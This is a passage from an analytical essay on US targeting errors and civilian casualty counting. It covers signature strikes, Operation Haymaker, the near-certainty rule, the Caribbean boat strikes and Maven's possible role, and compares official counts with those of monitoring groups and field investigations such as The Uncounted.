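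Even if each man found near a known operative is probably a fighter, counting them all as fighters undercounts civilians. Suppose four in five are fighters. A guess that any one of them is a fighter will be right 80 percent of the time, but about 20 of every 100 killed will be civilians, though nobody may be able to say which 20. The reported rule counts as civilians only the men whom intelligence happens to clear. Few will be cleared, because the people best placed to vouch for a dead man are his relatives, and the relatives of someone killed in a covert campaign had no office to take their evidence to.

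Some CIA officials objected too. One told the Times that the method was "guilt by association" and had produced "deceptive" estimates of civilian casualties. Another complaint was that officials counted the corpses without being sure who they were.

The White House denied the practice in May 2013. In a summary of its new rules for drone strikes, it acknowledged that men of military age may be non-combatants and rejected the idea that everyone near a target was deemed a combatant. This doesn't flatly contradict the Times, because under the reported rule, too, intelligence could clear some of the men. The summary also described new guidelines, which don't settle how officials had counted the dead in 2011, and, as Childress and Boghani point out, it never defined a combatant. The reported practice seems more credible than the denial, partly because several officials described it, including critics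 inside the agency, and partly because leaked military documents later showed a similar label in use.

### Operation Haymaker

The Drone Papers, which The Intercept published in October 2015, included slides on Operation Haymaker, a campaign in which American special operations forces hunted named al-Qaeda and Taliban figures in north-eastern Afghanistan. Between January 2012 and February 2013, Haymaker's airstrikes killed more than 200 people, of whom no more than 35 were the intended targets. During one five-month period, nearly nine in ten of the dead were not the intended targets.

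The military recorded the others as "enemy killed in action". According to the source who leaked the slides, it kept that label on unidentified men unless evidence later showed they had not been fighters, which is nearly the same rule the Times had described for the covert campaign. Many of them may well have been fighters, since insurgent commanders tend to travel with armed men, but the slides don't show how many were.

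Haymaker was built around personality strikes, so its low share of intended targets among the dead isn't an error rate for signature strikes. It indicates how many unidentified people a force may kill even when it targets named individuals. The success rate also depends on whether we count strikes or deaths. Suppose 50 strikes, each aimed at one man, killed 35 of those men and 165 other people. Then 70 percent of the strikes killed their target, but only 17.5 percent of the dead were intended targets. If officials record the other 165 as enemies, the official share of enemies among the dead is 100 percent.

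### The rules from 2013 to 2025

The near-certainty standard of May 2013 came with the further conditions that the target pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans and that capture be infeasible. The standard covered the target's identity, so read literally it rules out signature strikes, which target people who haven't been identified.

Signature strikes continued anyway. In January 2015 the CIA hit a compound that it believed belonged to al-Qaeda, without knowing exactly who was inside. The strike killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein, an American development expert, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian aid worker. The administration confirmed that it had been a signature strike, and Obama called the operation "fully consistent with the guidelines". The strike may have met the standard, which governs how confident officials must be before they fire. Hostages kept indoors presumably never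 appear on drone video, so longer surveillance would have made the officials more confident without revealing that hostages were there.

President Biden replaced the first Trump administration's looser rules with his own in October 2022. On 30 January 2025 Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and restored his first-term rules, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks*. Those rules set a lower bar for establishing the target's presence and also allowed exceptions on civilian harm. Charlie Savage reported in the New York Times in 2021 that the rules for some countries had required near certainty that women and children would not be harmed, but only reasonable certainty for adult civilian men. Under those exceptions, military-age men had weaker protection before a strike, as well as a lower chance of being counted as civilians after it.

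### Did near certainty save 320 lives?

Raman and colleagues estimate that the stricter standard averted 320 civilian deaths in Pakistan while it lasted. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's database gives a minimum and a maximum number of civilian deaths for each strike, and they added up the midpoints by month.

Their method, regression discontinuity in time, treats the months just before a policy change as a stand-in for what would have happened without it. In simplified form:

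civilian deaths in a month = baseline + trend over time + β × (0 before the change, 1 after) + noise

The researchers fit one trend line to the months before the change and another to the months after it. The gap between the two lines at the time of the change is β, the estimated effect of the policy. The method assumes that nothing else affecting civilian deaths changed abruptly at the same time.

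The raw number of civilian deaths per strike fell from 2.3 before July 2011, the date Raman and colleagues chose for the change, to 0.5 afterwards. The database has 263 strikes and 607 civilian deaths for the first period, and 167 strikes and 90 civilian deaths for the second. The drop at the changeover estimated by the regression is about 12 or 13 deaths a month when the researchers fit the lines to 22 months on each side, and about 8.5 when they use 48 months.

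The study's weakest point is its choice of July 2011, almost two years before Obama announced the policy. Officials told the researchers that the standard had come in gradually, 18 to 30 months before the announcement. One of these officials, Luke Hartig, was among the standard's principal authors and so not a neutral witness. The researchers then ran a test that searches the casualty data for its sharpest breaks, found one at July 2011, and used the same data to measure the size of the drop there. Such a search will usually find some break in a noisy series, and an ordinary significance test will then overstate how unlikely that break is to be chance.

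Even without a correction for this, the results are borderline. The paper calls the drop statistically significant, and some of its calculations support that. In the most cautious version, which allows for error in the shape of the trend lines, the chance of seeing so large a gap by luck is about 7 percent with the shorter window and 14 percent with the longer one, and none of the main results passes the usual 5 percent threshold. The paper also found no clear jump in civilian deaths per strike when it analyzed individual strikes instead of monthly totals.

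A single very deadly strike close to the changeover can also pull the first trend line upwards. In March 2011, a strike on a tribal meeting at Datta Khel killed about 40 people, many of them civilians according to local accounts. The average month before the change had about 12 civilian deaths.

Raman and colleagues consider several rival explanations. Militants may have changed their behaviour, and by 2011 the United States had killed many of the most dangerous leaders, which left fewer targets worth a strike. The researchers found no abrupt change in the number of strikes or in combatant deaths. This is evidence against a sudden shortage of targets as the explanation, though strikes did fall from about five a month to about three over the whole period. They would have liked to compare Pakistan with a place where the standard didn't apply, but the data for Afghanistan weren't good enough.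 They treat better drone technology as secondary because they assume, but don't show, that the standard governed how people used it.

The figure of 320 comes from a simulation. For each strike after July 2011, the computer drew at random the civilian toll of an earlier Obama-era strike, repeated this 5,000 times and averaged the draws, which came to 2.8 deaths per strike. The researchers subtracted the actual deaths and added up the differences. A cruder calculation gives nearly the same answer:

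(2.3 − 0.5) deaths per strike × 167 strikes ≈ 300

The 320 is essentially a before-and-after comparison, with the whole difference attributed to the rule. It is accurate only if, without the rule, strikes in 2014 would have kept killing civilians at the rate of 2009 and 2010, whatever else had changed in the meantime.

The study's measure of precision is also flawed, because it counts everyone whom the database doesn't list as a civilian as an intended target. By this measure, Raman and colleagues find that precision rose from 69 to 95 percent. But the Bureau worked from news reports and official statements, and a 2014 commentary in The Intercept criticized the press for routinely calling unidentified victims "militants" because anonymous officials did. Haymaker could score close to 100 percent by the same measure. The fall in reported civilian deaths is too large to be explained by labelling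 alone, and tighter rules plausibly caused a good part of it. But neither the 320 nor the 95 percent should serve as a benchmark for how accurate human targeting was before AI.

### The boat strikes

Since September 2025 the US military has been attacking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs. By 1 December 2026 it had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels, according to the CNN tally *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026). The White House justifies the strikes legally as self-defence against trafficking groups it has designated as terrorist organisations. Critics, including experts and some officials, call the strikes extrajudicial killings because they consider the crews civilians, even if the crews are criminals.

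Admiral Frank Bradley, who ordered the first strike, told senators in April 2026 that the campaign rests on "processes perfected over the last 25 years of persona targeting", meaning the targeting of people. Officials' private account to Congress sounds closer to signature strikes. Representative Sara Jacobs said after a briefing in October 2025 that the Pentagon did not think it needed to identify the individuals on a boat, only to establish a connection to a designated group or an affiliate. The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties* adds that the connection could be "as much as three hops away". If each person has 50 contacts with no overlap, one gang member has 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 people at three hops. Real contacts overlap a lot, but in a small port where smuggling is a common job, three hops could include most of the town.

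Senator Tim Kaine revealed in 2026 that the presence of narcotics on board is not one of the criteria for targeting boats, according to The Intercept's *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (2026).

### Who was on the boats

President Trump said that the 11 people killed in the first strike, on 2 September 2025, were "positively identified" members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. Bradley reportedly told lawmakers that intelligence officials had verified all 11. But seven government officials told The Intercept (2025) that the military had admitted in briefings that it did not know exactly whom it was killing. Representative Jim Himes thought the military might have known who "one or two" of the 11 were.

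Smugglers usually crew a boat like that with two or three people, so 11 was an odd number. Two people who attended a classified briefing said that Rear Admiral Brian Bennett of the Joint Staff was asked whether some of the dead could have been victims of human trafficking, and that he answered, "They could be." In later briefings officials said that one of the 11 belonged to a designated group and the other ten were "affiliates". Two officials who heard this found the explanation vague, but had the impression that little more than a conversation with a member might make someone an affiliate. Two of the people on board survived the first missile and could have been asked who the others were, but a second missile killed them about 45 minutes later.

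Reporters have since identified some of the dead in this and other strikes. The Associated Press' *Trump accused boat crews of being narco-terrorists* (2025) describes the lives of nine men, based on interviews in Venezuelan coastal villages. Residents and relatives said that the men had been running drugs, most of them for the first or second time, for at least $500 a trip. They included labourers, a fisherman, a motorcycle taxi driver, two low-level career criminals and a local crime boss. Airwars describes a later investigation by journalists from five countries, who found that the crews were often day labourers who took the job as a last resort.

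On this evidence, the military was often right about what the boats were doing but wrong, or at least careless, about who was on them. Nine men are a small sample, and reporters could trace only those whose families would talk. But relatives have strong reason to deny drug-running, so they are fairly credible when they admit it. More surveillance wouldn't settle whether running drugs made the men lawful targets, because that is a legal question.

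Coast Guard boardings provide a rough check on how often suspicions of drug smuggling are wrong. Between September 2024 and early October 2025, the Coast Guard stopped 212 boats that it suspected of carrying drugs towards the United States, and 41 of them, about 19 percent, had no contraband. At that rate, about 16 of the 81 destroyed vessels would have been carrying none. The military may well require stronger evidence for a strike than the Coast Guard does for a boarding. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators that forces had called off strikes several times when a boat did not meet the criteria or there was doubt. Some crews also throw their cargo overboard before a boarding, which would make the 19 percent too high. If analysts recorded which of the boarded boats they would have nominated for a strike, the boardings would show how often those nominations were right, evidence that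 a strike destroys.

The Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties for 2025 found that the boat strikes killed no civilians that year, according to two officials quoted in The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026). The strikes killed more than 120 people in that time. The report had gone to Congress but had not been made public. It attributed 153 civilian deaths to American attacks in Yemen, so the department did record civilian deaths from some operations.

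The count of zero civilian deaths seems to follow from the definition. A spokesperson for Southern Command, which runs the campaign, said that everyone killed was an affiliated member of a designated group and was actively transporting illicit material. If being on the boat is enough to establish affiliation, no passenger can be a civilian, and an investigator who accepts the definition cannot find a civilian death. The rule on military-age men at least allowed, on paper, for later evidence to clear someone. Southern Command has not published any names or boat-by-boat evidence that outsiders could use to test its claim.

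### Maven's reported part

It is unclear whether AI helped to find the boats. The newsletter article *Why won’t the Pentagon say if it’s using AI* (2026) presents circumstantial evidence that it did. Palantir's product sheet lists Southern Command among Maven's users, and the platform can automatically detect objects across hundreds of kilometres of imagery. An intelligence official told Katrina Manson that Maven had helped to detect, classify and intercept more than three dozen suspicious vessels, and that the agency could classify a vessel three times faster than a human analyst. Cameron Stanley, who now oversees Maven and once advised Southern Command on technology, told her that the command had used Maven to find a drug boat that a crew later boarded.

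Southern Command won't say whether it used Maven in the strikes. A source familiar with the operations said that Special Operations Command, whose forces carried out the first strike, was adamant that it had not used Maven. In March 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked General Francis Donovan, Southern Command's head, to promise not to use AI in a decision to use lethal force. He replied that in the previous night's targeting process "there were only humans involved", and added, "The data was helping us make decisions." His answer would be truthful whether Maven had flagged the boat and a person had approved the strike, or Maven had played no part.

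Jesselyn Radack, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, argues that the unrelenting tempo of the strikes suggests the use of AI. The tempo is weak evidence, because drone strikes were about as frequent before Maven existed. Eighty-one vessels in 15 months is one every five or six days, and Raman and colleagues cite an average of one drone strike every 5.4 days outside declared war zones under Obama. Her stronger argument is that finding small, fast boats across a vast ocean means searching more imagery and radar data than people can easily watch, which is the sort of work Maven does.

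Even if Maven did find the boats, its accuracy at finding them would be a small part of the problem. A vision model can correctly identify a speedboat heading north, but information about the affiliation of the people on board has to come from another source. Bradley has confirmed that the NSA, which intercepts communications, was heavily involved.

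## Official and independent counts of civilian deaths

Southern Command's count of zero civilian deaths in the boat strikes is, at least formally, the result of a procedure that binds the whole US military, set out in the Department of Defense's Instruction 3000.17, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023). Monitoring groups such as Airwars use other methods and usually arrive at higher totals. Both kinds of count cover civilian deaths rather than targeting errors, but most attempts to measure those errors have to start with them.

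### From a report of harm to an official count

The instruction requires each regional command to keep a civilian harm assessment cell, whose staff collect reports of harm. Reports can come from the unit that carried out the strike, intelligence agencies, journalists, monitoring groups, or a relative who fills in a web form. Before going further, the cell needs the date, time and specific location, and some indication that the strike hurt people or damaged property and that American forces may have been responsible. If anything is missing, staff should go back to the source where practicable.

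Next, staff do an initial review. They check whether the report duplicates another, then search the records of US operations for a strike near the reported place and time. If they find none, they can recommend closing the case, and many cases end there. In 2024 Africa Command closed five reports, four of them because staff couldn't connect the report to any American strike, according to the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025). An unmatched case closes in the same way whether another country's aircraft dropped the bomb, a witness named the wrong village, or the strike log has a gap.

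If the review finds a possible strike, the cell or another unit carries out the civilian harm assessment. Nobody directly involved in the strike may take part. The assessors look at whatever is reasonably available, which can include drone video, planning records, social media and interviews, and write a report for the commander or the commander's designee. That person can approve it, send it back with guidance or give the job to another unit. Because the person who approves the conclusion may be running the campaign, the process is less independent than an audit would need to be.

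Assessors must decide whether US operations "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties, meaning a probability above 50 percent. On paper, the test is quite generous. A report passes if there is reason to believe that American forces killed or injured civilians and the other available information doesn't give greater reason to believe that they didn't. The instruction doesn't require anyone to examine imagery first. A believable account from a relative should therefore be enough if nothing contradicts it.

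Even when applied fairly, the test can give a biased total, because it turns each probability into a yes or a no. Suppose a command receives 100 reports. Given the evidence, 30 of them are 90 percent likely to be true and 70 are 40 percent likely.

official count = reports above 50% = 30

expected number of true reports = 30 × 0.9 + 70 × 0.4 = 55

Official counts can also be too high. If officials accepted 100 reports that were each 60 percent likely to be true, they would count all 100 when only about 60 were true. But information after an air strike is usually thin, so undercounts are probably more common. The total also excludes reports still awaiting assessment.

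Under the instruction, assessors should also give a lower and an upper bound, or at least the upper one, when they can't settle on a number of casualties. The annual reports for 2024 and 2025 give only single figures.

Commanders can order a fuller investigation, and they must reopen an assessment or start an investigation if new information might change the result. After a strike near El Burr, Somalia, on 1 April 2018, Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, as The Intercept (2019) recounted. A year later the command admitted that the dead included a woman and a child. Until that admission, any database that relied on the press release would have listed them both as enemies. Civil society groups then supplied more information, and in August 2025 the *U.S. Africa Command Quarterly Civilian Harm Assessment Report* (2025) raised the official count to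 three by adding a teenage boy whose death the command hadn't known about.

### How monitoring groups count

Airwars researchers search local-language news and social media daily for claims of civilian harm, according to the group's *Casualty Recording*. They collect the sources on each incident, try to locate it and grade it on the scale in Airwars' *Methodology*. A "fair" incident has two or more credible sources and a likely or confirmed strike nearby on the same date. A "weak" one has a single source, though often with photographs or the victims' names. Researchers mark an incident "contested" when sources disagree about who did it or whether it harmed anyone, and "discounted" when the evidence shows that the dead were combatants or that somebody else was responsible.

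The top grade, "confirmed", means that the attacker has accepted responsibility. The share of incidents with that grade therefore measures how much an attacker admits, and a well-documented massacre that nobody admits to is still graded "fair". Airwars also adapts the scale to local conditions. Sources in Gaza rarely name the attacker because they take the attacker's identity for granted, so Airwars needs only one source to name the attacker before it counts an incident there as credible.

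The Bureau of Investigative Journalism studied American covert strikes from 2010 to 2020, mostly through press reports. Its method, set out in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Our methodology*, was to record a range for each strike. Where credible sources differed over the number of dead, researchers kept the lowest and the highest figure, after dropping early figures that later reports had corrected. Where only one source reported civilian deaths, or other sources contradicted it, they entered the civilians as 0–X, with X as the highest number reported. Three hypothetical strikes show how this adds up:

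| Strike | What the sources report | Civilians recorded |
|---|---|---|
| A | Several list the same 4 civilians, and one adds a fifth | 4–5 |
| B | One newspaper reports 3 dead villagers, the others only militants | 0–3 |
| C | All report between 7 and 9 dead militants | 0 |
| Total | | 4–8 |

The minimum is cautious because it treats every disputed or single-source claim of civilian deaths as false. The true toll could exceed the maximum, which leaves out unreported strikes and civilians whom every source called militants. The Bureau used only the minimum in its charts. Raman and colleagues' study of the near-certainty rule used the midpoints, which would give 1.5 civilian deaths for strike B, a number that no source supports.

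The Bureau kept no separate tally of militants, because the word has no accepted legal definition. Researchers had names for fewer than a third of the more than 3,000 people reported killed. New America, a Washington think tank, has a separate category for the unknown dead. For Somalia it has also asked Africa Command for death tolls. According to New America's *AFRICOM Provides Death Tolls for 2025 Strikes* (2025), the command supplied tolls for six sets of strikes whose press releases had given none, which brought the tally to about 76 combatants in 14 strikes. Asking the command is a sensible way to get figures that nobody else has, but because those figures are the command's own, an auditor would learn very little from finding that New America's list agreed with the command's.

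### Strikes outside war zones, 2009 to 2015

On 1 July 2016 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published the government's first official toll for counter-terrorism strikes outside "areas of active hostilities", which in practice meant mainly Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. It counted 473 strikes from January 2009 to December 2015 and estimated that they had killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 non-combatants. The Bureau's range for the same years was 380 to 801 civilians, so its minimum was more than three times the official maximum.

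Officials attributed the difference to their better intelligence and to misinformation that militants had planted in local media. Their definition of "non-combatant" probably contributed too, since it excluded anyone the government considered part of the enemy's forces. Outsiders could not test these explanations because the release combined the figures for all countries and all seven years. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism concluded that this made serious comparison impossible.

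Individual strikes allow a rough check of the official total. In December 2009 an American strike on al-Majala in Yemen killed 44 civilians, 22 of them children. The Bureau published all their names, which it had translated from a Yemeni parliamentary inquiry. If the official total included all 44, it left only 20 to 72 civilian deaths for the other 472 strikes, including the one on Datta Khel, which killed roughly 40 people. So either nearly all of the remaining strikes killed no civilians, or officials had classed many of the dead at al-Majala and Datta Khel as combatants. The second seems more likely, given how several officials had described the counting of military-age men.

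President Obama had ordered the government to publish these figures every year. It did so once more, in January 2017, reporting 53 strikes and one non-combatant death for 2016. President Trump revoked the requirement in March 2019. Congress still receives annual reports, but they cover only the military, so no regular official count now includes CIA strikes.

### Yemen in 2025

Those annual reports are usually named after section 1057 of the defence authorisation act for 2018. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025 reached Congress on 10 August 2026, according to Human Rights Watch. It lists 153 civilians killed and 243 injured that year, all in Yemen, where American forces bombed the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of the north, for seven weeks that spring. All the casualties came from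 three strikes: one on Sanaa on 6 April, which killed 5 people, one on the port of Ras Isa on 17 April, which killed 80, and one on a migrant detention centre in Saada on 28 April.

The report's table lists 68 killed and 47 injured in Saada, but the text below it lists 47 killed and 68 injured. The report's total of 153 deaths uses the table's figures. With the figures in the text, the totals would be 132 killed and 264 injured. The table is probably right, since it matches the toll that the Houthi authorities announced at the time, but someone should have caught the discrepancy. The report's cover also has the same cost estimate, reference number and date stamp as the previous year's. The date, 4 April 2025, is two days before the earliest of the three strikes, so staff seem to have typed over the old file.

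For each strike, the report says that "the involved unit" made no site visits and interviewed no witnesses because the area was contested. The assessors used American intelligence, imagery and open sources. Exact figures like 80 and 68 presumably came, directly or indirectly, from people on the ground. According to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), the group had referred all three incidents to the military. The official toll for Ras Isa is within 5 percent of Airwars' minimum of 84, but the two numbers probably share sources, so their closeness is weak evidence that either is right.

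Airwars counted at least 224 civilians killed in at least 30 incidents during the campaign. The official count equals 68 percent of Airwars' minimum for deaths and 10 percent of its minimum for incidents. The military accepted the two mass killings and one smaller strike. If Airwars' own toll for those three is close to the official one, about 70 deaths remain, spread over 27 incidents, an average of two or three each. The 68 percent may be a fairly satisfactory measure of how much of the campaign's harm the official count captured, but the 10 percent matters more for auditing targeting, because a decision to strike the wrong house is one error whether it kills two people or eighty.

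The share of deaths officially acknowledged was much lower in the war against Islamic State. By January 2019, according to The Cipher Brief, the Pentagon had acknowledged killing 1,190 civilians in Iraq and Syria since 2014, while Airwars had counted at least 7,200. The Pentagon's figure was about 17 percent of Airwars' count.

The Yemen figures may still rise. On 1 February 2026 Central Command, which ran the campaign, was assessing 15 other incidents that non-governmental organisations had reported. If all 15 are among Airwars' 30 incidents and the command accepts every one, it will have accepted 60 percent of Airwars' list. Past delays don't suggest this will happen soon. A year earlier the command was assessing eight such reports about strikes in Yemen in 2024, and the new annual report gives no outcome for any of them, though some may be among the 15. In the same report the department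 accepted for the first time that an operation at Al Baghdadi, Iraq, in January 2018 had killed eight civilians. In that case the assessors did have witness interviews and site visits.

These numbers give rates of civilian harm, which differ from error rates because not all harm comes from mistaken targeting. Airwars cites an estimate of more than 1,000 strikes in the campaign, so up to about 0.3 percent of them led to civilian harm that the military has accepted. Using Airwars' count of 30 incidents, the share is about 3 percent if each was one strike. At Ras Isa the port itself was the target and most of the dead worked there, so nothing suggests that analysts had mistaken it for something else. The strike on a building full of detained migrants looks much more like the result of misidentification or an outdated record.

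The annual report doesn't explain what caused the harm in either case, although identifying causes is one of the six purposes of an assessment under Instruction 3000.17. The instruction also lists the minimum data that commands should keep on each case, including the munition, a description of the target and whether the strike was planned or improvised. The list doesn't include whether software nominated the target, so an official who wanted to compare AI nominations with human ones would have to work that out from other files.

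### Why the counts differ

Different definitions explain part of the gap. The instruction limits the count to civilians "who are protected as such", which leaves out anyone who has lost that protection by taking part in hostilities. A broad enough definition of the enemy can reduce the count to zero, as in the boat strikes. Airwars starts with local sources' descriptions of the dead and removes anyone whom it or others can show was a combatant. A man whom nobody can classify will therefore tend to appear as a civilian in Airwars's count but not in the official one.

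Counts can also differ because of how they attribute deaths. The section 1057 reports cover only weapons that American forces operated. The Coalition against Islamic State attributes all civilian deaths to its members jointly and doesn't name the country responsible, so its totals need not match the American ones. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) cites a Guardian investigation which found that undeclared Emirati strikes in Somalia, flown from a base that hosts American personnel, had apparently killed civilians. A villager could reasonably blame the United States for such a drone strike, while Africa Command could truthfully find no matching strike of its own.

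The military and the monitors also have different evidence. The military has strike logs, cockpit and drone video, intercepted calls and the reasons for the strike. Monitors have accounts from neighbours and relatives, funeral notices and photographs of the rubble. Military records can show whether an American aircraft was there, but local sources are usually better on who was inside the building. A good estimate needs both, but monitors can't see the military's classified evidence, and the military often can't or won't visit the site.

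I think the burden of proof matters most, because it decides what happens when nobody knows.

The US military counts a civilian death only after somebody reports it, staff match it to a strike and a commander approves the finding. The people who know where and when a death occurred often have the least access to the Pentagon. After American forces attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send Southern Command its documentation of civilian casualties and learned that the command had no way to receive it, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The Pentagon eventually directed Airwars to its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which had lost most of its staff. The department has also stopped work on the database in which commands were to record all civilian casualty cases in one format.

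In May 2026 the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. He knew of "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions" used there, while Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents. Under the written test, a credible report should pass if nothing outweighs it, even without corroboration. Cooper's remark suggests that in practice the command waits for confirmation from its own sources, a much harder standard to meet.

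### Disinformation and the monitors' reply

The military's objections to outside counts have some merit. The Department of War argues that some organisations rely heavily on media reports, which can be incomplete or wrong, and that its own assessors have planning data and intelligence that nobody else can see. Enemies also have a motive to invent civilian deaths or to report dead fighters as civilians. In Houthi territory, the officials who announce death tolls belong to one side in the war. Iran's Press TV fabricated reports of a series of American drone strikes in Somalia that never took place.

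But the Bureau itself exposed those reports, according to Airwars' *Bureau of Investigative Journalism*, and kept Press TV's claims out of its totals. It also excluded casualty figures from the Pakistan Observer, a newspaper it didn't trust. Monitors publish and grade their sources, so a reader who distrusts single-source claims can leave them out, whereas nobody outside the government can redo an official assessment. Monitors also don't always give the higher figure. For the Sanaa strike of 6 April 2025, which hit the home of a sheikh who may have belonged to the Houthis, Airwars initially assessed that three or four civilians were killed, while the military accepted five.

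The best evidence for the monitors' reports is that officials have repeatedly accepted their cases, as at El Burr and in all three Yemen strikes. Outside monitors can therefore find deaths that the military hadn't acknowledged after its own checks. The other 27 incidents in Yemen may be less solid, because the military may have accepted the best-documented cases first. Examining a random sample of the 27, with access to both the strike logs and the witnesses, would settle much of the argument.

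Instruction 3000.17 also lets commanders withhold or delay publication to avoid amplifying "known or suspected disinformation". Suspicion alone is enough, and an outsider who never learns of the report can't check whether the suspicion was justified.

### What the military publishes, and what Africa Command has stopped publishing

The American system of reporting civilian deaths has faults, but Airwars describes the United States as one of the only countries whose military publicly reports the human toll of its actions. Because the Coalition reports jointly, its other members can take part in a bombing campaign without publishing their own tolls. NATO headquarters in Kabul used to give the Bureau casualty data along with details of its air attacks, but then stopped.

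Africa Command was one of the more open American commands, and its press releases used to estimate how many people each strike in Somalia had killed and whether any were civilians. A release of 12 April 2025 still included these estimates, but later ones did not. A spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Doug Halleaux, said the command was withholding them "as the new administration settles in", according to DeCamp, in *AFRICOM Says It Won’t Share Info on Casualties in Somalia Strikes*. He expected a new policy to follow. In December 2026, with at least 104 declared strikes in Somalia that year, the releases still had no casualty figures.

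FDD's Long War Journal (2026) reports that some releases now also omit the area of the strike, and warns that its own count of strikes may be too low as a result. For just over a month in early 2025, it was unclear how many strikes the command had declared, until New America's *How Many Strikes Has AFRICOM Declared in Somalia in 2025?* (2025) reported the command's answer of ten. Without the number of strikes, outsiders can't calculate even a crude rate of harm per strike.

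In May 2025, General Michael Langley, then head of US Africa Command, said the command was "still very transparent" because anyone could report harm through its website, according to Capital FM's *AFRICOM still ‘very transparent’, Langley says amid casualty disclosure concerns* (2025). The command acted on six reports of civilian harm that year, two of which came through the website. It launched at least 124 strikes in the same year, and many people living near the targets would struggle to find the online form.

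Halleaux had also promised that the quarterly civilian harm reports would continue. In January 2026 the latest one on the command's website, AFRICOM's *Civilian Harm Report*, covered the period to 30 June 2025. The command had received no new reports of harm in the first half of that year, so the four new reports among the six it acted on in 2025 must have arrived in the second half, for which the website had no quarterly report. The instruction requires commands to list such cases at least quarterly, though it allows exceptions, and a lapse in government funding that autumn may have caused some of the delay.

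The missing details weaken the independent counts too. Airwars can grade an incident "fair" only if there was a likely or confirmed strike nearby on that date. When Africa Command doesn't disclose where it struck, a credible report from a Somali village is more likely to stay graded "weak", and the victims' family has less information to help them fill in the date and location on the web form.

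## What investigators found when they checked individual strikes

The most reliable way to learn who died in a strike is to visit the site, interview residents and compare their accounts with the attacker's records. Military assessors rarely do this, and monitoring groups mostly work from a distance. Reporters and human rights researchers have done it, or something close to it, for a few hundred strikes. Most of those strikes date from before AI-assisted targeting was widespread, so the results mainly measure the judgement of human analysts.

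### Every bombed site in three parts of northern Iraq

For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalist Azmat Khan and the journalist and sociologist Anand Gopal chose three areas that Islamic State had held: the centre of Shura, a small town; the centre of Qaiyara, a larger one; and Aden, a crowded district of eastern Mosul. They avoided verification bias by visiting every site there that aircraft had hit while Islamic State was in control, 103 in all, whether or not anyone had reported a death.

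At each site, the investigators interviewed witnesses and searched the rubble for bomb fragments, and for weapons or remains that would suggest fighters had been there. They compared satellite images from before and after the strike. They mapped each neighbourhood door to door, marking the houses where Islamic State members had lived, and checked every reported death with local administrators, security forces or health officials.

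The Iraqi air force had bombed the same towns, so the investigators still had to work out which strikes were the Coalition's. US Air Force analysts in Qatar compared the coordinates of each site with the log of Coalition strikes and called the site a "probable" Coalition strike if a logged strike lay within 50 metres.

| Distance from a logged Coalition strike | Sites | Sites where civilians died | Share | Civilians killed |
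|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 metres | 30 | 6 | 20% | at least 21 |
| Up to 600 metres | 65 | 15 | 23% | at least 54 |

The wider limit is defensible because the log was unreliable. The nearest strike it listed to Qaiyara's water plant was 600 metres away, but the Coalition itself had posted a video of a direct hit on the plant.

According to the Coalition, 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or one in 157. Khan and Gopal found a rate of one in five, which is 31 times as high. Their strict sample had only 30 strikes, so a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 39 percent, but even 8 percent is 12 times the official rate.

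The two rates cover different kinds of strike. Khan and Gopal looked only at built-up areas, while the official figure includes strikes on fighters in open country, where civilians are scarcer. Their method may also have missed strikes on moving vehicles, which leave less evidence than strikes on houses. But they also left out western Mosul, where the bombing was probably deadliest. Location can't explain the whole gap, because the official count was also far too low for Qaiyara itself. The Coalition said it had killed one civilian in or near the town, and the Iraqi air force acknowledged none. Khan and Gopal found that 13 of the 40 strikes on the town centre had killed 43 civilians, 16 of them children.

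They also tried to establish the reason for each deadly strike. About a third had hit civilians near an Islamic State target. In about half, they could find no such target nearby. If that half also holds for the Coalition's strikes alone, then roughly one strike in ten killed civilians with no evident military target:

20% × 50% = 10%

This is about the closest anyone has come to a misidentification rate for a whole set of strikes, though it is very rough. It leaves out strikes that hit the wrong building when nobody was home, and it includes strikes on places that a real target had already left. One of the Coalition's main informants in Qaiyara told Khan and Gopal that he had spotted a mortar under some trees near the rail yard and passed on the coordinates. Islamic State moved the mortar before the aircraft came, and the strikes killed five members of one family.

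### Ninety-five minutes of video

Basim Razzo, an account manager for Huawei, lived in eastern Mosul next door to his brother. On 20 September 2015 the Coalition bombed both houses, killing his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. It posted a video in which it called the buildings a car-bomb factory.

Part of the military's investigation, which Khan and Gopal obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, shows how analysts had identified the target. Intelligence reports described the houses as an Islamic State command centre, probably because the group had once briefly occupied a government compound beside them. A drone then filmed the property for a total of 95 minutes over three days. Investigators conceded that "no overtly nefarious activity was observed". But when men opened a gate to visitors, analysts considered this consistent with a headquarters. They saw no weapons, but noted that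 Islamic State fighters hid theirs. They also saw no women or children outdoors, but most of the filming took place in fierce afternoon heat, in a city where women rarely went out for fear of the religious police.

In Pollanen's formula, all of this had a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a family home would have looked the same. The video should have left the analysts about as sure as a single outdated report could make them, but they treated it as confirmation.

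The Coalition decided within six weeks that the report of civilian deaths was credible, but then left the case out of its public count, which a spokesman called "an administrative oversight". When Khan and Gopal asked about the strike a year later, a press officer said the log had no entry for that date. The investigation that followed concluded that the targeting process "remains sound".

### The military's own files

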